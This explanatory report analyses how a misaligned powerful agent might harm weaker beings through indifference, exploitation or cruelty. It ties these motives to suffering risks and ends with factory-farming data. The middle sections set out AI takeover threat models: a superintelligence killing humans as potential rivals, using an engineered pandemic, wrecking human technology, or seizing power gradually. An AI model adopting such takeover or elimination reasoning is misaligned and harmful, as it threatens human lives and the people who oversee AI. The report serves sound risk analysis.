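# Indifference, Instrumental Use and Cruelty: Three Ways a Misaligned Powerful Agent Could Harm the Weak

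## Three motives and three outcomes

A misaligned agent is an agent, usually an artificial intelligence (AI) system, that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Much of the writing on AI safety asks what would happen to people if such an agent became far more powerful than they are. A common answer is that they would die, because the agent would want the land, energy and matter they depend on and would have no reason to spare them. A powerful agent could also harm weaker beings because it had a use for them, as people do for hens, or because it wanted them to suffer.

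Indifference tends towards extinction, instrumental use towards exploitation, and cruelty towards deliberate torment. Someone whose main concern is suffering has to distinguish between these outcomes, even though someone mainly concerned with human survival might treat them all simply as disasters. A dead victim no longer suffers, while a farmed or tormented one may go on suffering for as long as the agent lasts.

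### Goals and suffering risks

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps achieve something else, as most people want money. Agents with very different terminal goals can share instrumental ones. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), settling space would serve almost any powerful agent because it leads to control over the most resources. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* describes goal preservation as another shared instrumental goal. An agent judges any proposed change to itself by its current goals, so it will generally try to make its future versions keep them. If the first AI able to defeat its rivals could also fix its goals this way, its attitude to weaker beings might stay fixed too.

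This is why some writers worry about s-risks, short for suffering risks. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish define an s-risk as a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, far beyond all suffering on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk instead requires the suffering to be significant compared with all the future suffering that people could expect to influence. On either definition, an s-risk differs from a risk of extinction. The Center's example is an event that creates 10^25 unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10^35 happy ones. The event is a catastrophe of suffering even though it involves no extinction and most lives go well.

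In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) requires an s-risk to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. Baumann therefore does not count animal farming as an s-risk that has already come about, despite its scale. DiGiovanni reports that the number of land animals people kill for meat rose from at least 10 billion a year in 1970 to about 70 billion by 2020. So a bad motive creates an s-risk only if the agent also has the means to act on it at enormous scale.

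### What the agent stands to gain

The three motives differ in what enters the agent's utility, meaning the measure of how well an outcome serves its goals. Three quantities are enough to separate them:

- r is the value of the resources the victim occupies, such as land or energy.
- y is what the victim yields to the agent, such as eggs, labour or information.
- w is the victim's welfare. It is positive when life goes well, negative when suffering dominates, and zero when the victim does not exist.

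Now compare keeping the victim with removing it and taking the resources. The agent's net gain from keeping the victim is

K = by + cw − ar

where a, b and c are the weights the agent puts on each quantity. The last term is a cost, because resources that sustain the victim can't serve the agent's other purposes.

An indifferent agent cares only about the resources r. The victim yields nothing it wants and c is zero, so K = −ar. The agent does better without the victim whenever the resources are worth more than the trouble of taking them. An agent that uses the victim values the yield y and ignores the victim's welfare w, so K = by − ar. It keeps the victim as long as the yield is worth more than the upkeep. For a cruel agent, c is negative, so the agent gains as w falls. When the victim suffers, w is also negative, which makes cw positive. Real agents can have mixed motives. For example,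 a farmer may keep an animal for profit and also enjoy hurting it.

Some users put a small positive weight on welfare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hen's feed and space would be worth 10 elsewhere and her eggs sell for 12, so the farmer gains 2 by keeping her. A roomier cage would cost 1 more, produce the same eggs and make her life much better. A farmer with c at zero refuses it. A farmer with a small positive c buys it only if c times the improvement in welfare exceeds 1. Otherwise, both farmers keep her in the same cage. Baumann describes both agents who do not care about the suffering they cause and agents who would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifice required.

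Welfare can also matter to a user indirectly, because the yield may depend on it. A user with no concern for an animal still has a reason to keep it healthy if sickness lowers the yield, and a reason to make it suffer if suffering raises the yield. A user's treatment of its victims therefore depends on how production works, and can improve or worsen with no change in motive.

### Two tests

Nobody can directly observe an agent's weights a, b and c, but two hypothetical questions serve much the same purpose as knowing them. Like the symbols above, these questions are working definitions, not standard terms in the field.

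- **The vanishing test.** If the victim vanished, would the agent lose anything?
- **The relief test.** If the suffering stopped and all else stayed the same, would the agent lose anything?

A company that builds a road over an anthill is indifferent to the ants. If the ants vanished the night before construction, the company would lose nothing and might save some digging. Their suffering, if ants suffer, makes no difference to the company either.

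Battery farming, by contrast, is instrumental use with suffering as a by-product. The farmer would lose a hen's eggs if she vanished, but would lose nothing if she stopped suffering and still laid the same eggs in the same cage on the same feed.

A guard who tortures a prisoner for pleasure needs the prisoner there and needs him to suffer. If the pain stopped and nothing else changed, the guard would lose the one thing he wanted. From here on, "cruelty" means wanting a being to suffer as an end in itself. An interrogator who tortures the same prisoner for information may do him the same damage, but from a different motive.

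The interrogator belongs with two harder cases. A kidnapper mistreats a hostage and sends recordings to the family to hurry the ransom. A researcher injures an animal to find out whether a drug relieves pain. Both would lose something if the victim vanished. The result of the relief test depends on what "all else" includes. If only the set-up stays the same and the outcome can change, both lose something, because recordings of a comfortable hostage put less pressure on the family and an animal that feels no pain can't show whether a painkiller works. If the ransom and the data also stay the same, neither loses anything.

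The sadistic guard loses on both readings, and the hen farmer loses on neither. So suffering can also be a means, a role between by-product and end. An agent that uses suffering as a means will cause it deliberately, but will stop if it can get the same result another way.

Both readings are necessary, and the doctrine of double effect helps show why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a foreseen side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. The standard example contrasts a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, with a bomber who attacks a military target and foresees that civilians will die. Some critics argue that an agent intends as a means only what it believes strictly necessary for its purpose. The terror bomber could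 then deny intending the deaths, because the enemy only had to believe the civilians were dead. McMahan (1994) warns in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* that so narrow a view makes the traditional doctrine "limitlessly permissive". The relief test would be too permissive in the same way if it always held the ransom and the data fixed, because the kidnapper's violence would then count as a by-product, which it plainly is not.

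People are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it, according to research by Joshua Knobe described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. For example, many would say that someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a worker to save a rare wildflower intends the worker's death, but that someone who does so to save five people merely foresees it. This bias would affect judgements about whether the agent intended the suffering. Asking what the agent would lose doesn't remove the bias altogether, but it directs attention to the agent's goals and away from the observer's verdict.

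### Using a victim and removing an obstacle

The vanishing test closely follows a distinction in Quinn (1989), *Actions, intentions, and consequences*. In *Nonresponsible Killers*, McMahan (2018) quotes Quinn as distinguishing harmful agency that "benefits from the presence of the victim" from harmful agency that aims to remove a difficulty the victim presents. McMahan calls the first kind exploitative and the second eliminative, and only the first needs the victim to be there.

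Elimination differs from a side effect because it is deliberate. McMahan imagines someone fleeing a murderer across a narrow, wobbly bridge with a hiker standing on it. If the fugitive shakes the bridge to throw the hiker off, that is elimination. If the fugitive just runs, foreseeing that the hiker will fall, the death is a side effect. An empty bridge would have suited the fugitive just as well in either case, so the vanishing test groups the two together, and indifference includes deliberate killing. An AI system that killed people because they might switch it off would have no more interest in their suffering than the road company has in the ants', even though it would look hostile.

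Quinn suggests that fatal exploitation is harder to justify than fatal elimination because the exploiter presumes that the victim is available for their purposes. Quinn is ranking how wrong the acts are, not how much the victims suffer. Someone focused on suffering may also rank exploitation as worse, because it can prolong a miserable life that elimination would end.

Quinn's distinction also puts the hen farmer and the sadistic guard in the same category. Both involve the victim in their plans, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Quinn does not require the harm itself to be useful. The relief test is meant to separate them, since the guard wants the victim's misery, while only the hen's presence is useful to the farmer.

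### Why motive does not settle the outcome

Each motive has a typical outcome, but the link is loose.

| Motive | Typical outcome | How it can turn out otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Victims die when the agent takes what they live on | Some survive where removing them costs more than their resources are worth |
| Instrumental use | The agent keeps victims for their yield, often in bad conditions | The agent exterminates them if the yield comes from killing, or if a cheaper substitute appears |
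| Cruelty | The agent keeps victims alive to suffer | It may run short of power or resources, but it has no reason to end the suffering by killing |

Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, shows how easily motive and outcome can be confused. Eden argues that the risks of AI arise from indifference, not malevolence, and gives three examples from human conduct. People destroy an anthill to build a motorway, they farm pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, and they hunted the sea mink to extinction without setting out to exterminate it. All three show a lack of concern for the animals, but only the anthill passes the vanishing test, because the builders would lose nothing if the ants vanished. The farmer needs the pigs, and the hunters needed the mink. The mink died out because people had a use for them, so in their case instrumental use led to extinction, the usual outcome of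 indifference.

Indifference to a being is different from indifference to its suffering. An agent that uses a being is indifferent to its suffering but still has a stake in the being. In this report, "indifference" on its own means that the agent gives no weight to the being's life or welfare and has no use for it.

Of the three motives, cruelty is the most closely tied to its outcome, because victims must be alive to suffer. Hatred that aims at extermination is a different motive, since it may cause terrible suffering along the way, but the suffering ends when the victims are dead.

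The formula for K also applies to victims who do not yet exist, which matters most for s-risks. An indifferent agent never gains by creating a being it has no use for, so it can't have more victims than the number of beings it finds. An agent that uses its victims gains by creating more of them as long as each is worth more to it than the resources needed to create it. A cruel agent has a similar incentive. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives examples of what an AI without concern for suffering might build, including a fleet of worker robots and computers that simulate past versions of Earth. If some of the resulting minds could suffer, such an AI would create them for even a slight benefit. It is an open question whether minds of that kind would be useful to an AI. If they were, the harm would not be limited to Earth's present population.

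### Kind people in indifferent institutions

The agent need not be a single mind. A company or a research programme also makes choices, and these may depend on costs and output even when the people who carry them out feel pity. *Some Thoughts on Cruelty*, a 1980 essay from The Animals Voice, warns that accusing researchers and factory farmers of cruelty may not help the animals. Most of these people are probably not sadists, so they can look inward, find no pleasure in the animals' pain and consider themselves cleared.

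In *Cruelty, Kindness, and Unnecessary Suffering*, the philosopher Tom Regan (1980) similarly argues that the case for stopping tests like the Draize test does not depend on the testers being cruel. In the Draize test, technicians drip a substance into one of a rabbit's eyes and measure the swelling, ulceration and blindness that follow.

We therefore have to ask the two questions about whatever makes the decision. An egg company whose staff are fond of hens may still choose its cages by cost per egg. The staff can handle the birds gently, but unless they can change what the company counts as a gain, its decisions will still give w zero weight. The same could be true of an economy of many AI systems, even if none of them wanted anyone to suffer.

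In everyday speech, people would call the egg company cruel. Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) distinguishes sadistic cruelty, which is enjoyment of another's suffering, from brutal cruelty, which is the absence of the pity or mercy one would expect. The everyday usage fits brutal cruelty, which covers both indifference and instrumental use as defined here, since neither gives real weight to welfare. Sadistic cruelty is close to cruelty in the narrow sense, except that Regan's sadist feels pleasure. A cruel agent as defined here only needs a goal that it achieves better when the victim suffers more, so a machine could be cruel without feeling anything.

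### Baumann's typology of s-risks

Baumann's classification, the best known in this area, sorts s-risks by how they come about. Incidental s-risks arise when an efficient way of reaching a goal causes a great deal of suffering that nobody intends. Baumann's examples are production modelled on factory farms, experiments on beings that can suffer, and entertainment that uses artificial minds with feelings. Agential s-risks arise when an agent intends harm, whether from sadism, hatred of an outgroup, a wish for retribution or a wish to coerce an enemy. Natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on a great many planets, involve no powerful agent. Baumann offers these scenarios as informed guesses and allows that together they might make up only a small fraction of the real risk.

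Indifference and instrumental use both fall under incidental s-risks, and cruelty falls under agential ones. But nearly all of Baumann's incidental examples are cases of use, which fits the point that an agent with no use for other beings seldom has a reason to create more of them. The main exception is a civilisation that spreads wildlife to other planets as it makes them habitable, with no thought for the animals.

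The two schemes differ on suffering used as a means. Baumann classifies experiments as incidental s-risks and threats as agential ones. Many experiments cause suffering only as a by-product, but a researcher who studies pain needs the subjects to suffer, just as a kidnapper who sends recordings of a victim's suffering does. Both would accept a substitute that worked as well, so a classification by motive groups them together, however differently one judges their aims.

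Entertainment is harder to classify. Baumann mentions gladiator fights and public executions, and notes that violent games and films have no victims as long as they stay fictional. Spectators who would be just as happy with convincing actors are using the victims instrumentally, while those who would feel cheated to learn that nobody was hurt come closer to cruelty.

Natural s-risks, as DiGiovanni describes them, are a form of indifference, although they seem to fall outside a scheme of motives. They could result from future civilisations that do not prioritise reducing unnecessary suffering. The powerful agent would leave the animals alive and take nothing from them, but would not help them either. Baumann thinks natural s-risks are less worrying than the other kinds, partly because nobody has observed life beyond Earth.

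## How indifference could lead to extinction

AI researchers disagree about whether a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, would wipe out humanity. Some think it would kill everyone almost by default. Others think sparing people would take so few of its resources that even slight concern for them could lead it to keep most of them alive.

### Soares's argument

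Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, set out the case for expecting human extinction in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). His argument is about an AI that is powerful enough to do as it likes, cares nothing for people, and has goals that, like most goals, are easier to achieve with more resources.

An indifferent AI would treat living things as fuel and raw material. Soares quotes his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that people are "made of atoms which it can use for something else". Citing a figure from memory, Soares says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though the AI can collect it only once. The Sun and the asteroids hold far more, but the AI can use them and still harvest the biosphere if doing so yields more energy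 than it takes. A faster start also lets its probes reach galaxies that the expansion of the universe would otherwise carry out of reach.

The AI could also kill people indirectly. If it built a Dyson sphere, a structure of collectors around the Sun that captures all of its output, Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputes much of the post, thinks the by-products of very fast industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate, and he considers this more important and more plausible than the Dyson sphere.

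Soares's remaining reason is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a serious competitor to the first. He expects that killing people would be easier than monitoring them closely enough to stop every attempt, or than protecting all the AI's infrastructure from whatever they built. Killing them for this reason would be elimination in McMahan's sense, the deliberate removal of an obstacle.

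These reasons require different degrees of indifference. Burning the biosphere yields so little that only an AI with almost no concern for people would do it. To protect people from the loss of their habitat, an AI would have to slow down or build shelters, so it would have to care enough to accept those sacrifices. Killing people as potential rivals requires the least indifference. An AI that was mildly fond of humans might still kill them if it thought they could defeat it, just as someone who likes dogs may shoot one that attacks. But this reason applies only if the AI is weak enough for humans to threaten it.

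Soares says the post covers only the case of total indifference. The prediction that everyone will die also requires the premise that a real AI would be indifferent. Soares believes this too, because he thinks making a very capable AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts once it reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. The post refers readers elsewhere for the reasons.

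### What it would cost to spare humanity

In a reply beneath the essay, Christiano estimates that the chance of an AI takeover involving billions of deaths is nearer 50% than 99%. An AI takeover here means misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power from humans. Christiano mainly objects that Soares does not quantify what the AI would gain by killing humanity. Christiano guesses that doing so would increase the AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

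Nearly all of what an AI would lose by keeping Earth liveable comes from delay. Christiano guesses that this would slow the AI's expansion by more like a month than a year. If galaxies slipped out of reach at a steady rate over ten billion years, a month's delay would lose about one part in 120 billion of them. The energy in the biosphere is negligible compared with even this loss, and so is the danger from human rivals, at least for a very powerful AI. Christiano thinks that a moderately advanced civilisation could bring the chance of serious trouble from humanity well below one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

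For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on things most of them care about only a little, such as preserving the environment. If sparing humanity takes so small a share of the AI's resources, its desire for more hardly matters, and the outcome depends on whether it likes or dislikes people even slightly. In the notation of the previous section, ar is so small that cw can outweigh it even when c is tiny.

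Christiano thinks that preferences form messily and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little, for good or ill, about the civilisation that made it. He can imagine putting the chance of this as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

Christiano nonetheless expects a great many deaths, mostly for other reasons. If several AI systems fight each other, a head start of a few days may win the war for one of them, even though it gains nothing for AI systems as a group. Sparing people could then mean that AI gives up a large share of everything rather than a billionth. A weak AI might kill people to succeed in taking over. An AI might also want something that leaves no room for people, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre, or might be too impatient to accept any delay. Christiano ranks each of these above the case of an AI that doesn't care about people at all and kills them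 for their resources.

Soares accepted part of this in the discussion that followed, calling it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans. But Soares would not count it as survival if the AI then replaced people with an improved imitation. Soares also doubted that AI systems would fight long wars over resources, because he expected one of them to gain a decisive lead quickly. So the two disagree more about what an AI with a weak preference would do than about how many resources it would take to spare people.

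In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent's other preferences distort a small preference. People who want to preserve nature might still, given the power, remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to make changes of its own. In their view, an AI's concern for people would benefit them only if it cared in just the right way, and few of the possible ways of caring qualify.

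### A share of resources or a price

The argument resumed in 2025 with *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a post by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Greenblatt, like Christiano, thinks that slight concern would often be enough. One commenter objected that this confuses two kinds of slight concern. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents would spend the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than put 1% of it towards apples.

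Suppose an AI could reach N galaxies and would lose a share s of them, or sN galaxies, by sparing humanity.

- If the AI sets aside a fixed share f of its resources for people, it spares them when f is greater than s.
- If it values people's survival at v galaxies, it spares them when v is greater than sN.

If sparing humanity delays an AI enough to lose it a billionth (s) of the billion galaxies (N) it could reach, it loses one galaxy. An AI that sets aside a millionth of its resources for people would give up as many as a thousand galaxies, so it would spare humanity. This holds for a universe of any size, because the loss and the amount set aside grow together. If an AI would give up only a fixed amount, the same delay in a larger universe would lose it more and could exceed that limit.

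An AI that prefers that people live could still let everyone die if it gives each life a fixed value. A reader of Greenblatt's post imagines an AI that counts each human killed as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000, so it values eight billion lives as much as eight million stars. The solar system has only one star, but a galaxy like ours has about a hundred billion. This AI would therefore give up the solar system to spare everyone, but it would let them die if sparing them meant giving up a whole galaxy.

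Greenblatt replied that "slight caring" means being willing to give up a small share of one's resources, and that a concern an agent would abandon to gain one more galaxy is only a slight preference. Greenblatt suggested that humans care in the stronger sense, since even people with fairly utilitarian views wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. Critics answered that this may be a human quirk and a poor guide to systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act in ways that earn reward. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might have a vast number of small concerns, each with as strong a claim on its resources as humanity has, so people could lose out even if the AI divided its resources among them.

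An AI's concern for people could also take the form of a rule. One reader of Soares's essay proposed that an AI trained on human culture might respect the boundaries of whatever beings it found already living. It would not want to create humans or especially like them, but it would leave existing ones alone. As long as the AI kept to this rule, it would not violate those boundaries even to gain a galaxy. Nobody has shown which form of concern, if any, a superintelligence would have. The case for the fixed share rests mainly on one example, the human mind.

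### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's post uses these considerations to estimate how many people would die if misaligned AI systems took over. Its central guess is that about 50% of people would die in expectation, with about a 25% chance of literal extinction. The 50% is an average over all the scenarios, weighted by their probability, so a coin toss between killing everyone and killing nobody would give the same figure.

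Three causes contribute. The figures for the takeover itself assume that industrial expansion has not already caused extinction.

| Cause of death | Chance that most or many people die | Chance of extinction | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| An active wish to kill | 8% | 4% | No figure |
| The takeover itself | No figure | 5% | 25% |
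| All causes | No figure | About 25% | About 50% |

Industrial expansion is closest to Soares's argument. Greenblatt agrees that it would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to keep people alive, but puts the chance that the AI would have at least a small reason at 85%. The AI might care about people itself, or it might expect a reward from other powerful beings who want humans to survive, such as aliens who might buy stored human minds. When asked to compare the two motives, Greenblatt gave about 60% of the weight to the expected reward and 40% to the AI's own concern.

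Greenblatt then allows a 20% chance that a small motive would fail to protect people. The AI might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, might be racing other AI systems, or might never get round to such a minor goal. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives a roughly 70% chance that people are spared. The AI might also have a much larger motive, with a chance of perhaps 30%, and devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it. That possibility cuts the failure rate from 20% to about 15%, so the chance that people are spared becomes 85% of 85%, or 72%. Greenblatt lowers the remaining 28% to 25% because some AI systems might not want rapid industrial growth at all.

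An active wish to kill people is a smaller factor. An AI might acquire strong preferences about humans because they feature so heavily in its training, but Greenblatt thinks that on reflection it would probably come to care about something less specific than the fate of the people now alive.

The extinction figures in the table sum to 24%, close to the stated total of 25%. Greenblatt estimates that about 35% of people die in the remaining 75% of takeovers, which adds 26 percentage points. The expected share of people who die in a takeover is therefore about half.

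The arithmetic is sound, but almost every input is a guess. Greenblatt describes the post as low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. The estimated loss from delay rests partly on physical reasoning, while the 85%, the 20% and the 30% are judgements about the psychology of a mind nobody has built. The reader who gave the star figures put the chance that an AI would have even a slight reason to keep people alive at only 10% to 15%. If that replaces the 85% and nothing else changes, the chance that people are spared falls from 72% to between 9% and 13%, and industrial expansion kills most people in well over 80% of takeovers.

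Greenblatt's estimates have also changed. In a 2023 comment on Soares's essay, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. Together these imply extinction in a third of takeovers. Greenblatt later revised the 50% to about 20%. In a comment on the 2025 post, Greenblatt raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to about 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25%. If the extinction figure covers industrial expansion alone, as the context suggests, the total chance of extinction rises to nearly a third.

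### Killing people to take or keep power

Deaths during the takeover depend less on how much the AI cares about people. Greenblatt thinks a tiny motive to keep people alive would do little to prevent these deaths, because sparing people would put the AI's whole future at risk rather than a billionth of it. Only a strong concern for people would make much difference.

The AI's strength matters more, because a system only slightly more capable than humanity would face threats from missiles, sabotage and rival AI projects, and an engineered pandemic would remove much of that danger. A system with overwhelming power could leave people alive at little risk to itself. Greenblatt adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and that having many rogue AI systems makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from mass death.

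Greenblatt counters that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and that avoiding bloodshed is often the plotters' best strategy. Killing many people early could provoke a stronger response, whereas an AI could build power gradually and keep human allies. Several commenters found the comparison weak. People who seize a country usually want subjects to rule and foreigners to trade with, and an AI might need neither. Past coups may therefore be better evidence of how rulers who have a use for people behave than of how an indifferent AI would.

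Extinction is also much harder to achieve than mass death. A research team writing in Scientific American began with the hypothesis that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to wipe them out. This argument seems strongest for a war or a pandemic, which would have to reach every island and remote valley. Greenblatt guesses that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity. But being scattered would not protect people if industry boiled the oceans, which may be why Greenblatt assigns three times as much extinction risk to industrial expansion as to the takeover itself.

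### Few deaths or nearly all

In 2026, the researcher John-Clark Levin argued that superintelligence should be expected to kill either relatively few people or nearly everyone, partly because humans would fight back. Levin argues that people who saw an AI heating the oceans as a by-product of its activities would either defeat it early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids also tend to keep working under strain until they collapse, and deaths then rise sharply. Levin loosely compares this pattern to airliner accidents. About half of fatal accidents kill everyone aboard, and only a small minority kill something like a third or a half of the people aboard.

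Levin estimates a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves a tiny remnant in something like a zoo. Unlike Greenblatt's estimate, these are not conditional on a takeover. Levin also gives a conditional figure of about 89% expected deaths, far higher than Greenblatt's 50%. But that figure follows only if a takeover happens in exactly the 37% of cases where more than 1% of people die, and if the 8% of cases in between kill half of humanity on average. It excludes takeovers in which almost everyone survives, the outcome Christiano and Greenblatt think slight concern could bring about. Some of the gap therefore comes from different definitions of a takeover.

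The point about resistance is harder to dismiss. In Greenblatt's industrial scenario, people die while the AI expands, and they would surely try to stop it. But an AI already beyond challenge could ignore or contain the resistance, and its decision would again depend on whether it cared enough to build shelters. Levin also warns that current AI systems often misbehave by lapsing into delusion or malice. A superintelligence that did the same might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests, and we couldn't predict its actions from calculations about galaxies.

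Other recent figures are for the overall risk of extinction, so they also account for the chance that no takeover happens. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%. If takeover were the only route to extinction and Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction given takeover were right, Hubinger's figure would imply a takeover risk above 40% in that decade. With Levin's numbers, in which 29 of the 37 points are extinction or close to it, a takeover risk of about 13% would be enough.

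Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) estimates a 4% risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within one year and 15% within three. It says most people "could die" if humans permanently lost control of a superintelligence. In 2023, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%. Together with the three-year figure, that implies a 7% or 8% risk of a loss of control within three years that kills billions.

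### How much suffering extinction would involve

None of these estimates measures suffering. Extinction could in principle be painless, if everyone died at once without warning, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to prefer a painless method. It would choose whatever method was fastest, was safest for itself or took the fewest resources, and how much people suffered would depend on that method.

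Some of the likely methods would kill slowly. A reader of Soares's essay suggested that an AI worried about rivals could destroy human technology, since eight billion people living like cavemen could not soon build another superintelligence. The reader also noted that most people depend on global supply chains to survive. Without them, billions would face hunger, thirst and untreated disease, and probably violence over what was left. A climate wrecked by industry could kill in much the same ways, and also through extreme heat. If Levin is right about resistance, people would also be fighting a losing war.

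The total suffering would be terrible but limited. If, for illustration, eight billion people each suffered severely for six months before dying, that would be four billion person-years of severe suffering, the same as 4,000 people kept in that state for a million years. The deaths of everyone now living would fall far short of an s-risk on Baumann's definition. The animals that would die with the biosphere would add a great deal to the total, perhaps far more than the humans, but their deaths would also happen only once. Farming and the suffering of wild animals on Earth would then end.

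Takeovers that leave survivors are harder to assess. An AI with a slight wish to keep people alive could still destroy the biosphere and move them into shelters, or scan their brains and run them as software. Greenblatt counts people as dead if the AI alters them against their will in ways they would consider at least as bad as death. Survivors could also face outcomes worse than death, as Greenblatt notes, so a low death toll doesn't guarantee little suffering.

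People who survived would not have to be miserable. Greenblatt thinks that once the AI has accepted the initial delay, giving people an entire star to live on would take almost none of its resources. Good conditions would then require little more than bad ones, so an AI that kept people alive for their own sake would have little reason to treat them poorly. An AI that kept them alive for some other purpose might never consider their comfort.

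## Farm animals and use for products

Farming is by far the largest example of a powerful species keeping weaker ones for what they yield. Most people who buy eggs or bacon don't want to hurt hens or pigs, and neither do most farmers. Most of the suffering on farms comes from the effort to produce food cheaply, although some slaughterhouse workers abuse animals for the sake of it.

Competition explains much of how farms treat animals. Suppose two farmers sell identical eggs, but one gives each hen twice the space. That farmer has higher costs, so unless customers will pay extra, the farm earns less and may close. The farms that survive tend to be those that spend on welfare only where it raises output.

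### Since *Animal Machines*

In 1964, the British campaigner Ruth Harrison published *Animal Machines*, which described farms that had begun to keep laying hens, calves and chickens raised for meat in close confinement indoors. Harrison argued that people acknowledge cruelty, in the everyday sense, only when it stops being profitable. After a public outcry, the British government appointed a committee under the zoologist F. W. Rogers Brambell. It concluded in 1965 that a farm animal should at least have enough room to turn round, groom itself, get up, lie down and stretch its limbs.

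Governments have moved slowly towards that standard. The European Union banned bare "battery" cages from 2012 but still allows "enriched" ones, which have perches, a nest area and a little more space. Meanwhile, US poultry prices rose only half as fast as other prices between 1960 and 2004, and chicken consumption rose from 9.4 kg a person in 1950 to 39.2 kg in 2005.

People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) data compiled in Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens, and the 4.2 billion ducks outnumbered pigs, sheep and cows combined. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) records that the world produced 374 million tonnes of meat and 100 million tonnes of eggs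 in 2024.

Most farm animals are small because well over a hundred chickens are needed to supply as much meat as one cow. A buyer who cares only about the price per kilogram has no reason to prefer one large animal to a hundred small ones. So when chicken becomes cheaper than beef, the number of animals grows much faster than the amount of meat.

Farmed fish are even more numerous. The FAO records them by weight, so others estimate their number. Fishcount's *Numbers of farmed fish slaughtered each year* estimates that 130 billion were slaughtered in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. The number rose ninefold between 1990 and 2019. Most farmed fish suffocate in air or die in ice slurry without being stunned first.

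Estimates of how many of these animals live on factory farms are rougher. Anthis and Anthis (2019), in *Global Farmed & Factory Farmed Animals Estimates*, estimate that 74% of farmed land animals and virtually all farmed fish do. They warn that the land-animal figure relies heavily on older numbers whose method is unclear. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory farmed* gives a figure of 94% for land animals and fish combined.

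The combined share of land animals and fish kept in factory farms depends little on the number of fish. Anthis and Anthis estimate that farms hold 31 billion land animals and between 39 and 216 billion fish at any time. Across that range, the share moves only from about 88% to 97%. It depends much more on whether a typical fish farm counts as a factory farm. The US figures rest on better data, at least for land animals. *US Factory Farming Estimates* (Anthis, 2024) puts the share at 99% overall, with over 99.9% of chickens raised for meat and about 75% of cows.

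### Why crowding pays

Cage space costs money, so a farmer has a reason to fill it. *Effect of Cage Density on the Performance* (Rios, Bertechini and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment at a Brazilian university that kept 10, 12 or 14 hens in identical cages. In the fullest cages, each hen had 321 square centimetres, about half the area of a sheet of A4 paper.

The table gives their results for hens aged 45 to 64 weeks. The last column is illustrative, based on prices of 10 cents an egg and 30 cents a kilogram of feed, and a purchase cost of 1.5 cents per hen per day.

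| Hens per cage | Space per hen (cm²) | Eggs per hen in 100 days | Eggs per cage per day | Illustrative margin per cage per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 450 | 92.9 | 9.3 | 45 cents |
| 12 | 375 | 91.7 | 11.0 | 53 cents |
| 14 | 321 | 90.1 | 12.6 | 61 cents |

A hen in the most crowded cage laid about 3% fewer eggs than a hen in the least crowded, but the cage produced 36% more eggs in total. The crowded hens also ate less, 104 grams of feed a day compared with 111. The cage and the building cost the same however many birds they hold, so profit rises with the margin between egg income and feed cost.

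Adding a hen is profitable if her eggs, minus those her cage-mates stop laying, are worth more than her feed and purchase price. In this trial, going from 12 hens to 14 added a net 1.6 eggs a day. In the formula for K, crowding reduces r, the resources each hen takes up, enough to more than offset the fall in y.

More hens also died in the most crowded cages. Between 25 and 44 weeks of age, 1.25% of hens died in cages of 10, 1.05% in cages of 12 and 6% in cages of 14. Rios and colleagues replaced the dead birds, which makes the cages of 14 look more productive than they would be on a farm. But even if 6% of the hens had died on the first day and nobody had replaced them, the cages of 14 would still have yielded about 11.9 eggs a day each, more than the cages of 12.

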